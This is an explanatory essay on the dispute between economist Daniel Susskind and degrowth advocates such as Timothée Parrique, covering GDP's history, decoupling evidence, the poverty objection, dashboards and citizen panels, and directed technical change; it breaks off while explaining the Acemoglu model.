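# Daniel Susskind's case against degrowth and for changing the direction of growth

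## What is the dispute between Susskind and degrowth about?

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who writes about technology, work and economic growth. According to Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind*, he became its Mercers' School Memorial Professor of Business in 2025 and had earlier worked in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. His publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Daniel Susskind*, also lists research posts at Stanford and at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and membership of the UK government's Expert Panel on AI and the Future of Work.

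In *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024), Susskind argues that societies should keep pursuing economic growth but change the kind of growth they get. He devotes a chapter to rejecting degrowth, a body of thought and a movement whose advocates want rich countries to plan to produce and consume less. Timothée Parrique, a degrowth economist at the University of Lausanne, replied in *A response to Daniel Susskind* (October 2025). The two agree on more than the titles suggest, and some of their dispute arises because "degrowth" has several meanings.

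### How GDP became a goal

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Growth is the increase in GDP from one period to the next. Economists usually adjust GDP for inflation and divide it by population, since higher prices or more people can raise it without making anyone better off.

The pursuit of growth is recent. Susskind (2024) points out in *We Must Change the Nature of Growth*, an essay drawn from the book, that Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all expected economies to end in a "stationary state", and that almost nobody spoke of growth as a goal before the 1950s. Mill even looked forward to the end of expansion, as Purdy (2025) notes in *Rethinking economic growth*, a review of the book. Nor could any government have aimed at growth before someone had worked out how to measure the size of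 an economy.

The American economist Simon Kuznets did much of that work. In January 1934 he gave Congress a report on national income, for which he and a staff of eight had canvassed business owners and managers across the country. Kunkel (2024), in *The Intractable Puzzle of Growth*, recalls that Kuznets had doubts about his own method. He thought the total should leave out advertising and armaments and should include housework, but later economists mostly ignored him. Governments first made major use of the statistic in the Second World War, to budget for the weapons Kuznets had wanted to exclude. They needed to know how much of their output they could divert to fighting, and John Maynard Keynes designed a measure for Britain to answer that question.

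Susskind credits the Cold War with turning GDP from a measure into a target. The United States and the Soviet Union never met in open battle, so they could not compare territory gained or losses inflicted, and they compared growth rates instead. A larger economy could pay for a larger military, and faster growth seemed to prove that a country's own system, whether market or central planning, was the better one. In 1961 the newly founded Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich market economies, set its members the target of raising their joint GDP by 50 per cent in a decade, or a little over 4 per cent a year.

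Governments kept pursuing growth after these military reasons faded because it was convenient at home. It raised tax revenue without higher tax rates, and it let politicians promise something to everybody. Kunkel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who could believe that the United States would afford both his Great Society welfare programmes and the war in Vietnam. Purdy takes the same point from Susskind's book: while the economy kept growing, governments could put off arguments about inequality or the natural world by spending more. Susskind and the degrowth writers both want to reopen those arguments.

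### The growth dilemma

Susskind uses the term "growth dilemma" for the conflict between what growth has given people and the damage it has done. He credits growth with two centuries of progress. In 1820, 8 in 10 people lived in extreme poverty; today 1 in 10 do. Over the same period, illiteracy fell from 9 in 10 to 1 in 10, and people began living longer, healthier lives.

These figures show that output and welfare rose together, but not how much of the improvement in, say, literacy came from higher incomes and how much from the decision to build schools. Susskind sometimes says only that growth was "associated" with human flourishing, and sometimes makes the stronger claim that it freed billions from subsistence. His opponents do not contest the broad picture, though. Kunkel, who is hostile to the book, says that on this subject Susskind is arguing for something people already accept.

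The historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which Purdy reproduces and calls educated guesses at best, give an idea of how much the world economy grew and how unevenly the gains were shared. World GDP per head grew by about 0.05 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, and by 2.91 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. From 1820 to 2003, GDP per head rose nearly twentyfold in Western Europe and its offshoots in North America and Australasia, but only about sevenfold in the rest of the world. Average income in the richer group was roughly twice that in the rest of the world in 1820, and more than five times as high by 2003. This gap matters because degrowth is a proposal mainly for the richer group.

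Susskind sets five kinds of harm against the gains from growth. His book describes the growth of recent decades as "climate-destroying, inequality-creating, work-threatening, politics-undermining and community-disrupting". The technologies that made people richer also made them more unequal. Some industries flourished while others collapsed, and places that depended on the collapsed industries lost both jobs and a source of shared meaning. Susskind counts artificial intelligence, along with climate change, among growth's dangerous products, because people cannot yet properly control its effects on labour markets and politics.

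Because this list is so long, Susskind can tell environmentalists that they underestimate the damage. The remark is slightly unfair, because degrowth writers put ecology first but have never confined themselves to it. Their movement also grew out of demands for deeper democracy and out of anthropologists' criticism of the idea that poor countries should copy Western development. Still, Susskind's complaint against growth as it stands is at least as broad as theirs, and he says plainly that the present path cannot continue.

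### What degrowth means

The word "degrowth" translates the French *décroissance*. It entered international academic debate at a conference in Paris in April 2008. In *Crisis or opportunity*, Schneider, Kallis and Martinez-Alier (2010) gave what is perhaps still the most popular definition. Sustainable degrowth is an "equitable downscaling of production and consumption that increases human well-being" and improves ecological conditions, locally and globally, in the short and long term. They added that people should choose it democratically. The central proposition behind the definition is that human progress is possible without economic growth.

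Degrowth has no generally accepted definition. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, reviewed 115 definitions in English and French from 2006 to 2024. He wanted one precise enough for economists and officials to use, so he left out those that describe degrowth as a broad philosophy and did not try to average the rest. He defines degrowth as a democratically planned downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints (the resources an economy uses and the harm it does to nature), with the burden shared equitably and wellbeing secured throughout.

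Only the first part is unique to degrowth. Many programmes promise fairness and democracy, but few propose shrinking the whole economy. Parrique prefers "downscaling" to "shrinking" because it implies a threshold, like the line on a ship's hull that marks how deep it can safely sit. The shrinking stops once the economy is back under that threshold. On estimates he cites, based on 2015 data, France was using 340 per cent of its available carbon budget, so its emissions would have to fall by about 70 per cent to fit within it.

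Degrowth would shrink some parts of the economy and let others grow, with the declines outweighing the expansions. Cars and cattle are obvious candidates for shrinking because they produce about a quarter of the emissions released on French territory. Schneider and colleagues expect renewable energy, shared transport and poor regions to keep growing. Advocates propose measures such as levies on frequent flyers, limits on advertising, energy quotas and shorter working hours.

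Kunkel objects that Susskind treats degrowth as a freeze on GDP, when most of its advocates mean a cap on the use of physical resources. Kunkel is right about the aim, but Schneider and colleagues do expect GDP to decrease, though they call this secondary. Parrique's short answer to whether GDP would fall is also yes. He wants output in rich countries to fall before it levels off, so "freeze" is, if anything, too mild a description for them. It is the wrong description for poor countries, because he does not recommend degrowth to them at all.

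Much confusion comes from using "degrowth" for a criticism, a policy and the kind of society that policy is meant to bring about. In his reply to Susskind, Parrique uses "objection to growth" for the criticism that growth should not dominate politics. He keeps "degrowth" for the transition, a planned reduction in countries that exceed ecological limits. He calls the resulting society "post-growth" and describes it as having a stable economy in harmony with nature, where people decide collectively, share wealth fairly and prosper without growth. He imagines it as post-capitalist, with not-for-profit cooperatives, local currencies and commons.

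Even these labels are not fixed. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research field, describes the field's central idea as replacing the goal of raising GDP with the goal of improving wellbeing within planetary boundaries. These boundaries are nine estimated limits to human pressure on the Earth system, including one for climate change. The central idea involves much less detail about institutions than Parrique's utopia does. A reader can accept the criticism without supporting the transition, or support the transition without wanting local currencies as well.

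Degrowth's main rival is green growth, in which GDP keeps rising while environmental damage falls fast enough. This depends on decoupling, which can be relative or absolute. Suppose GDP grows by 2 per cent a year. If emissions grow by 1 per cent, the decoupling is relative and the damage is still getting worse. If emissions fall by 1 per cent, the decoupling is absolute. But absolute decoupling alone is not enough for green growth, because emissions falling by 1 per cent a year take about seventy years to halve. Degrowth advocates can therefore accept that some countries have decoupled and still deny that any has done so fast enough.

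Degrowth is harder to distinguish from a recession, because output falls in both. Schneider and colleagues reserve "unsustainable degrowth" for recessions and depressions in which jobs disappear and poverty rises, and they contrast these with a voluntary, smooth and equitable transition. In January 2025 Parrique compared the difference to that between an amputation and a diet, both of which cause weight loss. By October, having read Susskind's chapter, he was willing to use the word "recession" himself and described degrowth as "a hypothetical recession with social-ecological benefits". Degrowth thus differs from an ordinary recession in the planning, the choice of what to cut and the protection of the people affected. A fall in output does not produce these automatically, so policy has to provide them.

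### Where they agree, and where they part

Both sides reject the present path and want GDP to stop being the supreme goal. They also make similar claims about technology. Schneider and colleagues argue that degrowth would not halt technical progress but would have it "redirected from more to better", and Susskind calls redirecting technological progress the great task of the present.

Parrique goes further and claims Susskind as a partial ally who embraces "weak degrowth" and "GDP minimalism" in chapters 6 and 7 of the book. The reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists also reports that Susskind would settle for a minimal, technical GDP for tasks like measuring taxable income, and describes a "less strong version of degrowth" in which growth is only one of the ends that a society might care about. Thomas (2025), in her *Review of "Growth"*, quotes his call for "demoting growth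 in the hierarchy of ends" and finds it paradoxical because it tends towards the position he criticises.

Susskind's views do overlap with degrowth, but the overlap is easy to overstate. GDP minimalism concerns only the use of a statistic, so it does not commit him to any view about the size of the economy. A government could use GDP only for tax forecasts and still preside over rapid growth. Weak degrowth commits him to more, because it means accepting slower growth for the sake of other goals. The Society's reviewer gives the example of a wealth tax, which a country might impose even if it believed the tax would slow growth. On Parrique's terms, Susskind therefore objects to growth as a supreme goal, but he does not support degrowth as a transition or a utopia, since he does not seek a smaller economy as a means to those other goals.

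In the 2010 journal issue that Schneider and colleagues introduced, the environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh argued that governments should be agnostic about growth and adopt good social and environmental policies whatever happens to GDP. Schneider and colleagues replied that good policies might include deliberate cuts in harmful production, but they admitted that nobody had yet shown such downscaling to be the best course. Susskind, like van den Bergh, refuses to treat GDP as the final test, but he is not agnostic about growth. "The starting point must be that we need more growth," he writes, because he thinks that neither the end of poverty nor good health care for all can be achieved without it.

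The remaining dispute is about the size of rich economies. Parrique lists three ways to reduce an environmental footprint: change the scale of production, change its composition (such as making trains in place of cars), or make each product cleaner. Susskind relies on the second and third, mainly through new technology. Degrowth advocates want those too, but they also want rich countries to produce less.

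Total emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. Suppose a country needs to cut its emissions by 3 per cent a year. If its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, emissions per unit must fall by about 4.9 per cent annually; if it shrinks by 2 per cent, they need to fall by only about 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to every other kind of environmental damage, from nitrogen pollution to the use of raw materials, though the required rate differs for each. Contraction makes the technical task easier but the social one harder, because wages, pensions and public services must all come out of a smaller total. Susskind is betting that ideas can reduce the damage per unit fast enough for the economy to keep growing, while Parrique is betting that societies can manage the contraction.

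## Why does he reject degrowth, and what do its advocates answer?

Susskind makes five objections to degrowth: it is unclear, it rests on a misunderstanding of where growth comes from, it is a deliberate recession, it is unimaginative, and it is politically impossible. Parrique answered all five in October 2025. There is no known reply from Susskind, and no known face-to-face debate between him and a degrowth advocate.

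### A movement that is hard to pin down

Susskind describes the degrowth literature as "contradictory and hard to follow", and full of jargon and quarrels between partisans. Parrique calls this harsh but partly true. He thinks his colleagues disagree more about wording than substance, and that degrowth is no harder to define than happiness or democracy.

The complaint is a fair comment on the literature, but it does not count against a precisely stated version such as Parrique's. It also weakens Susskind's own argument about world poverty, which assumes that degrowth means freezing GDP. Kunkel accuses him of "scant acquaintance" with degrowth's advocates, and reviews his book alongside *Slow Down*, a bestseller by the Japanese Marxist scholar Kōhei Saitō. Saitō calls it a common misconception that degrowth is mainly about reducing GDP. His own programme is "degrowth communism", in which the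 earth becomes humanity's joint property. Plenty of degrowth advocates ask for much less, so Susskind is at least right that one word covers very different plans.

### Infinite growth on a finite planet

Susskind argues mainly against the slogan that infinite growth is impossible on a finite planet. He thinks it comes from picturing the economy as a collection of physical things, such as farm equipment and factory machines. In his account, growth comes from discovering ideas for using resources more productively, and people can reuse an idea without using it up. Any number of engineers can use the same method of making steel at the same time, even though a tonne of steel in a bridge cannot also go into a ship.

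In its simplest form, the argument is that output equals the quantity of resources used times the value people get from each unit. If resource use stays constant and better ideas raise the value of each unit by 2 per cent a year, GDP grows by 2 per cent a year. GDP measures market value, not weight, so it has no built-in physical limit.

But the value people get from each unit of resources must keep rising without limit. At 2 per cent a year, it would need to be about 7 times as high after a century and about 20,000 times as high after five. The American economist Herman Daly, whose *Steady-State Economics* (1977) Kunkel discusses, expected such gains to run out. Engineers can economise on materials only so far, and beyond some point a "better" service is more a matter of taste than of productivity. In his book, Susskind imagines trillions of virtual worlds ten thousand years from now, each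 with simulated minds and its own economy. Such worlds would be one way round Daly's objection, but describing them doesn't show that anyone could build them.

Susskind also overstates his case when he writes that growth does not come from using more and more finite resources, since much of it has. Kunkel cites the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who explained Britain's industrial take-off by "coal and colonies", which supplied cheap fuel and cheap overseas goods. Ideas mattered too, but many of them were ideas for burning coal. Susskind needs only the weaker claim that future growth could come from ideas alone.

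Aghion, Boppart and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Endogenous Degrowth and Environmental Sustainability*, describe how that might happen. In their model, researchers can either raise material productivity, so that the economy makes more stuff, or improve quality. They shift towards quality for two reasons. As manufacturing becomes more productive, physical inputs account for a smaller share of costs, so there is less to gain from economising on them further. And as people grow richer, they spend more of their income on service-heavy luxuries such as restaurant meals, where quality matters more than it does for groceries. Material output eventually levels off, while quality and welfare keep rising. The paper gives the example of the iPhone 16, which has a footprint comparable to the iPhone 3's. In a September 2026 version, Aghion and colleagues add that American patents have also shifted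 towards quality.

Parrique says he has found no convincing theory of green growth that does without the "joker card" of technological progress. The model by Aghion and colleagues relies on technological progress too, but calling it a joker doesn't settle whether technology can make growth green, which is the point in dispute. It is more useful to examine the model's assumptions. It treats material production as the only source of emissions and gives quality and service work no footprint, though Aghion and colleagues mention that energy-intensive services like AI might change this.

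The "degrowth" in their title also differs from Parrique's, because material output stops growing but does not shrink. Once it levels off, emissions in the model fall only as fast as production gets cleaner, which is 1.7 per cent a year in the calibration. At that rate, they take about forty years to halve. Aghion and colleagues accept that the shift may come too late to avoid irreversible damage unless governments speed it up.

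### How fast would emissions have to fall?

Parrique's main reply is that Susskind confuses whether growth can go on for ever with whether rich countries can get back within planetary boundaries in the next few decades. Susskind writes that it feels "deeply parochial" to treat the last fifty years as a guide to the next fifty thousand. Parrique compares this to telling someone with lung cancer that doctors may be able to print new organs in 10,000 years. He gives the example of aviation, where airliners stay in service for 20 to 25 years and no carbon-free replacement is ready, so the only way to cut emissions before 2030 is to fly less.

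The distinction is sound, but the main number Parrique attaches to it is wrong. He writes that global emissions must fall by 3.4 per cent a year to get back within the boundaries by 2050, and that they rose by 3.1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2022. His source, *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025), tracks 35 social and ecological indicators. Both figures there refer to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, not to emissions. The boundary is 350 parts per million, and the level in 2021–22 was 416. Measured from the pre-industrial level, that is an overshoot of 94 per cent, which would have to shrink by 3.4 percentage points a year to disappear by 2050.

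The mistake makes the past look worse than it was, because the growth of total emissions has slowed. According to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, they grew by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. The mistake also makes the task look easier than it is, because the concentration keeps rising until emissions have fallen a long way. Fanning and Raworth doubt that returning it to the boundary by 2050 is even physically possible.

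A cut of 3.4 per cent a year still usefully illustrates how growth affects the task. Keeping warming below 1.5°C is a much stricter goal. Global Carbon Budget estimates that, to meet it, the world can emit no more than another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that it will emit 43.3 billion in 2026 alone. To stay within that budget, emissions would have to fall by about 22 per cent every year from now on.

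| Annual change in GDP | Annual fall in emissions per unit of GDP needed to cut emissions by 3.4% a year | Needed to cut emissions by 22% a year |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 5.3% | 23.5% |
| 0% | 3.4% | 22.0% |
| −2% | 1.4% | 20.4% |

To meet the less strict goal, the shrinking economy needs only about a quarter of the technical improvement that the growing one does. For the 1.5°C goal, the growth rate hardly matters, because no economy could plausibly shrink by anything near 22 per cent a year. Degrowth therefore helps most with targets that are demanding but not extreme.

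The world is not on course for either. Fanning and Raworth note that world GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022, which is a little over 3 per cent a year. If GDP has kept growing at roughly that pace, emissions per unit of GDP fell by a little under 3 per cent a year over the past decade. The 3.4 per cent cut with 2 per cent growth would require about twice that rate.

The table favours Parrique because it assumes that a shrinking economy would adopt clean technology as quickly as a growing one. Companies replace old power stations and vehicles when they invest, and investment usually falls in a recession. Parrique makes the same assumption when he draws on a 2025 World Bank analysis that divides changes in emissions into the effects of scale, composition and efficiency. In high-income countries, growth raised emissions almost as much as cleaner products and methods lowered them, so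 emissions fell only slightly. He concludes that rich countries could cut emissions much faster if their economies also shrank. But the World Bank analysis covers a period when economies were growing. Whether the reductions from composition and efficiency would continue in a contraction depends on whether governments could sustain green investment while the rest of the economy shrank.

Some mainstream growth theory leaves room for his view. Grimaud, Lafforgue and Rougé (2026), in *Does the climate challenge justify degrowth?*, model an economy that can use and research either a polluting fossil fuel or a clean alternative. They find that climate damage may make an initial phase of degrowth best for society, especially where fossil fuels are abundant. This result is theoretical and supports only temporary degrowth.

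### What the decoupling record shows

Susskind supports his claim that economies can grow while cutting emissions with a chart from the website Our World in Data, which shows 25 countries that did so between 2005 and 2019. Parrique objects that this is one old blog post in a field with more than a thousand empirical studies. His objection has weakened since, because later counts are higher. *Global carbon budget*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists 40 economies that grew while significantly reducing their fossil emissions in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade.

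*92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, from the British energy and climate think-tank ECIU, counts emissions where people consume the goods, so rich countries can't lower their totals just by moving their factories abroad. The 92 per cent in the title includes relative decoupling. Countries that decoupled absolutely between 2015 and 2023 made up just over 46 per cent of world GDP, compared with 38 per cent in 2006–2015.

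Susskind is right that absolute decoupling is real and spreading, but it is also slow and far from universal. CSIRO's 40 economies produce only 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. For 2026, Global Carbon Budget projects falls of 1.5 per cent in the European Union, 1.3 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent in Japan, and a rise of 4.4 per cent in India. Worldwide, fossil emissions should fall by 0.4 per cent, but partly because the conflict in Iran has disrupted oil supplies. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising.

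Parrique also complains that Susskind, like most economists who write on this subject, discusses only greenhouse gases. Cheap solar panels do not protect species or stop plastic pollution, and some ways of cutting carbon emissions make other problems worse. An electric car, for instance, needs 2.3 times as many minerals as a conventional one. On these other problems, the evidence is much less favourable to green growth. Fanning and Raworth find the world beyond at least six of the nine planetary boundaries. Between 2000–2001 and 2021–2022, annual production of hazardous chemicals rose from 933 million to 1,964 million tonnes, about as fast as GDP. Nitrogen fertiliser rose from 134 million to 193 million tonnes, which is relative decoupling, but it was already at more than twice the boundary when the period began.

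The ozone layer is the exception, as it has been roughly stable and the world is within the boundary. Governments achieved this by banning the chemicals that damaged it, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and their economies kept growing. This supports Susskind, who wants regulation to change what people invent and make. But it was an easy case, because industry found substitutes for a fairly small group of chemicals, and nitrogen in farming has no comparable substitute.

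### Is degrowth just a deliberate recession?

Susskind thinks degrowth advocates should stop objecting to the word "recession". He writes that it is the technical term for a fall in economic activity, and that calling for one is what makes their programme distinctive. He likens degrowth to a driver who runs over an animal and then reverses over the corpse to fix the problem. Parrique accepts the word but rejects the comparison, preferring to think of a driver who slows down before hitting anything. He lists policies meant to make the slowdown bearable: shorter working hours, job guarantees, redistribution, and tax and monetary reforms that would make public budgets less dependent on growth.

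How much this would hurt depends partly on what growth still does for people in rich countries. Parrique argues that human needs have limits. Patients need enough medicine and schools need enough teachers, but neither needs 2 per cent more every year for ever. Susskind suspects that growth keeps making people happier, but Parrique points out that Susskind supports this with four studies, the latest from 2013 and three by the same two authors.

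A separate dispute in 2026 produced newer evidence on this point. In June a team led by the French economist Thomas Piketty published the *Global Justice Report*, a plan for an equal and sustainable world economy. A core requirement is to hold growth per person in the West to between 0 and 0.5 per cent a year, whereas Parrique wants the economy to contract. In his *Financial Times* column *The shrinking arguments for slowing growth*, John Burn-Murdoch (2026) replied that growth still delivers what its critics care about. When he extended earlier studies by 15 years, he found that the incomes of the poorest fifth tracked national income even more closely than before. He also cites new research in which life satisfaction keeps rising with GDP per head, even in the United States, once researchers account for changes in people's standards of comparison.

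If Burn-Murdoch is right, stagnation has been bad for the poor in countries like Britain. But his evidence comes from economies that rely on growth for jobs and tax revenue, and Parrique's policies are meant to end that reliance. No one knows whether they would, because no rich country has tried a planned contraction. The burden of proof is on Parrique, since the harm that ordinary recessions do is well known.

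### Would it abandon the world's poor?

In his 2024 essay, Susskind repeats a warning, credited only to "others", that freezing GDP per person at its current level would mean either "abandoning 800 million people to extreme poverty" or slashing the incomes of the other 7.1 billion. The claim depends on the poverty line used and on how much money would have to be transferred, but he gives neither.

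If he means the World Bank's poverty line at the time, $2.15 a day, raising all 800 million people to it would cost about $630 billion a year, even if they had no income at all. That is less than 1 per cent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. "Slashing" is therefore the wrong word for a transfer of this size, though getting the money to the right people every year would be hard, and rich countries have never been very willing to transfer that much.

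The claim is much stronger with a more generous standard. Fanning and Raworth set the line at half the median income in a person's own country, or at least $15 a day, and 73 per cent of humanity falls below it. Lifting that many people out of poverty without growth would mean drastic cuts elsewhere. If Susskind means that a decent life for everyone requires the world economy to grow, he has a strong case.

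Even so, that argument does not count against degrowth limited to rich countries, which is all Parrique proposes. The limit also makes ecological sense. Fanning and Raworth estimate that the richest fifth of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, cause more than 40 per cent of the overshoot, while the typical contribution of the poorest two-fifths is about 4 per cent.

Susskind could still argue that a long contraction in Europe and North America might indirectly slow growth in poor countries, because they sell goods to rich countries and use technologies developed there. Parrique does not address this worry in his reply, and it is more serious than the one Susskind raises.

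### Imagination and politics

Susskind calls the degrowth movement's "lack of imagination" one of its most frustrating features. He thinks its members would settle for the world they inherited when ideas could take humanity somewhere far better. Parrique answers with an analogy from another degrowth theorist, Giorgos Kallis, that a piano has only 88 keys but can play endless music. Parrique cites frequent-flyer levies and energy-backed currencies as examples of the movement's imagination, and complains that economists have been proposing the same carbon tax since the 1970s. He says that answering ecological breakdown with a call for more research is like trying to lose weight by writing more nutrition books.

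Susskind has new technologies in mind and Parrique has new institutions, so each can fairly say that the other neglects his subject. Susskind's charge has some force against a permanently stable economy, which is Parrique's goal, but little against a temporary contraction, because later generations would be free to resume growth.

Susskind also rejects degrowth on political grounds, writing that it "would be impossible to achieve in the real world". If Jesus could not persuade everyone to give up their possessions, he argues, degrowth campaigners are unlikely to. Parrique admits that he can think of few places where a politician could win on such a platform. But he notes that many of its components already exist, from local currencies to citizens' assemblies, and that politics can change quickly, as it did with the Covid lockdowns, which few people had expected before the pandemic. In France,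 redistribution narrows the gap in living standards from 18:1 to 3:1, which would have sounded utopian two centuries ago.

These examples show that governments can do surprising things, but not that voters would accept a falling national income for years. People put up with lockdowns because they expected them to end. A country could also adopt every local currency on Parrique's list without its economy shrinking.

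Kunkel makes the same objection to Susskind. He argues that mainstream economists have for decades recommended taxes and controls to make capitalism sustainable, and that no government has ever imposed enough of them. He says Susskind imagines people riding the economy like a horse, when it is riding them. Kunkel is a Marxist and thinks the degrowth camp has the sounder moral instinct, but he is nearly as hard on his own side, and faults Saitō for never identifying who would bring about degrowth communism. Saitō hopes that 3.5 per cent of the population might be enough, a share that one political scientist has linked to successful non-violent movements. Kunkel replies that those movements overturned laws and governments, not an entire economic system.

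His criticism of Susskind is too sweeping, given that 40 economies have cut emissions while growing. But Susskind's route has its own political problem. Aghion and colleagues simulate a 20 per cent tax on material inputs in the United States, with the proceeds subsidising services. Pollution peaks twenty years earlier than it would without the policy. When the policy starts, however, the poorest 5 per cent of households lose the equivalent of 5.6 per cent of their income, because they spend a larger share of it on material necessities, while the richest 1 per cent gain 1.6 per cent.

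## What would replace GDP as the goal, and how could growth be redirected?

GDP leaves out the damage from pollution and does not show who gains or loses. It is therefore not enough to judge whether a tax that reduces pollution but leaves the poorest households worse off is worth having. So Susskind needs another way to judge how well an economy is doing, as well as tools for changing what it produces.

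### Two kinds of fault in GDP

Some of GDP's faults are technical, meaning that it is a poor measure even of economic activity. Susskind told the podcast The Creative Process that it misses much of the value of search engines and email, which are free to use. It is also poor at measuring products such as the iPhone, which has improved enormously while its price has changed little. Purdy adds that GDP excludes unpaid housework and care, which at commercial rates would be worth almost two thirds of Britain's GDP. Public services are included, but because they aren't sold, they are usually valued at what they cost to run. By that method, treating more patients in a hospital with the same staff and budget adds nothing to GDP.

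Better statistics could fix some of these faults, but not the moral ones, which come from treating market value as social value. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when they leave the forest standing. Cigarettes count at their market price, just as medicines do, and a rise in GDP counts the same whether it goes to everyone or to a few. Kuznets warned Congress as early as 1934 that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*, 2026).

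### Why not build a better GDP?

Susskind doubts that we should put a money value on clean air, equality and the rest and fold them all into an improved GDP. A podcast blurb, The Creative Process' *Growth*, may give the opposite impression, because it includes the sentence "We ought to pursue this morally enriched GDP measure" as though it were his proposal. In the full interview, he uses almost the same words to describe a popular view, which he then calls "probably a mistake".

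Susskind's objection to an enriched GDP is partly philosophical. In Purdy's summary, people value different things in different ways, and no common unit underlies them all. Susskind also objects to who would set the values. Suppose GDP rises by £30 billion in a year when a country drains a large wetland. The enriched GDP goes up if the statistical office values the wetland at £20 billion, but down if it chooses £40 billion. An official has decided whether the country made progress, and few voters will ever hear about it. Susskind thinks citizens should make such choices, not economists and statisticians.

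Real valuations vary at least as much. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, used a range of official carbon values to price the emissions the UK would avoid in 2050. Its *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) gives a range of £40 billion to £130 billion.

Susskind cannot avoid prices altogether, since he also favours a carbon tax, which requires a rate. But a parliament can vote on that rate in public. It can also set the rate needed to meet an emissions target, without deciding what a stable climate is worth.

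### A dashboard, and citizens to read it

Susskind would put his minimal GDP, confined to market production, on a "dashboard" beside a few separate measures. According to Purdy, these cover the environment, inequality, local communities, the labour market, the public finances and political life. The Society of Professional Economists' reviewer reports that Susskind doubts a richer dashboard could resolve the problem, which seems to contradict Purdy. The two accounts are compatible if the dashboard is only meant to show what is at stake, because somebody still has to choose when one measure improves and another worsens.

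Governments are considering a larger version of the same idea. In May 2026, a United Nations expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP (*Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators*, 2026).

Some conflicts between measures are only apparent. For example, people can work shorter hours without reducing output if they produce enough more per hour. Susskind hopes new technology will ease other trade-offs, but he expects some to remain. For these he proposes "mini-publics", panels of citizens who hear from experts, officials and industry and then deliberate. He told the NZ Herald that the weaker kind rely on volunteers, while the stronger kind make attendance compulsory, as in jury service. The panels' conclusions do not bind the government, though people expect it to respond. He places them between ordinary elections, which he finds too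 remote, and referendums such as the Brexit vote, which he finds too blunt.

Susskind's examples are citizen panels in Ireland on abortion, in France on euthanasia and in South Korea on nuclear power. They suggest that citizens can handle hard subjects, but each panel had one fairly well-defined question, whereas the question of how much growth to give up for equality comes up again with every budget. The Korean example also fits his theory awkwardly, because he praises the panel for concluding that the country needed nuclear power, which he says anybody who looks at the numbers already knows. If so, the panel protected politicians from blame for a technical judgement and did not settle a moral disagreement.

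Thomas, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, finds a deeper inconsistency. Susskind wants citizens to choose society's ends, but he also names them: "a healthy climate, fair distribution, strong communities, good work, functioning democracy". He could reasonably reply that his list is a proposal, which citizens may amend and whose items they must weigh for themselves. But that would make the choice of measures a matter for citizens too. Susskind himself says in *Technology answers the growth dilemma*, an interview with the software company SAP, that "what you choose to count becomes what counts", so whoever designs the dashboard has already made a moral choice.

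Thomas also asks why the general public should have priority over ethicists. Mini-publics can involve both, because ethicists could be among the experts who brief them.

### From a train to a boat

Susskind told SAP that policymakers tend to imagine themselves as train drivers, who can speed up or slow down but must follow the rails. He prefers to compare them to sailors, who can also choose a course. The course of growth depends on the incentives that lead people to develop some technologies and neglect others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Anomaly of Economic Growth* quotes a line saying that these incentives "are not fixed features of life".

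Parrique likes the boat metaphor, which fits his own comparison of an oversized economy to an overloaded ship. Susskind has to answer that changing course can reduce the damage enough, and his main tool for this is the price system.

Many prices leave out the harm a product does to other people, which economists call an externality. Suppose a dirty product costs £100 and its manufacture emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, while a clean alternative costs £120 and emits 0.1 tonnes. Buyers who look only at the price choose the dirty one. If the government charges £50 a tonne for emissions, the dirty product costs £150 and the clean one £125. The clean product is cheaper at any charge above about £22 a tonne.

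Besides changing what people buy, the tax changes what is worth inventing, because an engineer who finds a cheaper way to make the clean product can now sell to far more customers. If engineers eventually cut its cost from £120 to £95, it will be cheaper than the dirty product even without the tax.

### How incentives change what people invent

Economists call the theory behind this directed technical change. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, gave it a precise form for environmental policy. In their model, the economy combines clean and dirty inputs, and both need workers and machines. Researchers choose whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones, and they go where they expect more profit. The expected profit of clean research relative to dirty research is:

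Π<sub>c</sub> / Π<sub>d</sub> = (η<sub>c</sub> / η<sub>d</sub>) × (p<sub>c</sub> / p<sub>d</sub>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup> × (L<sub>c</sub> / L<sub>d</sub>) × (A<sub>c</sub> / A<sub>d</sub>)

The letters c and d stand for the clean and dirty sectors. η is the chance that a research project in each sector succeeds, p is the price of each sector's input, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much machines contribute to production. L is the number of workers in each sector, which determines the size of the market for new machines. A is the productivity that earlier research has achieved, on which new inventions build. If the whole expression is greater than 1, clean research is more profitable than dirty research.

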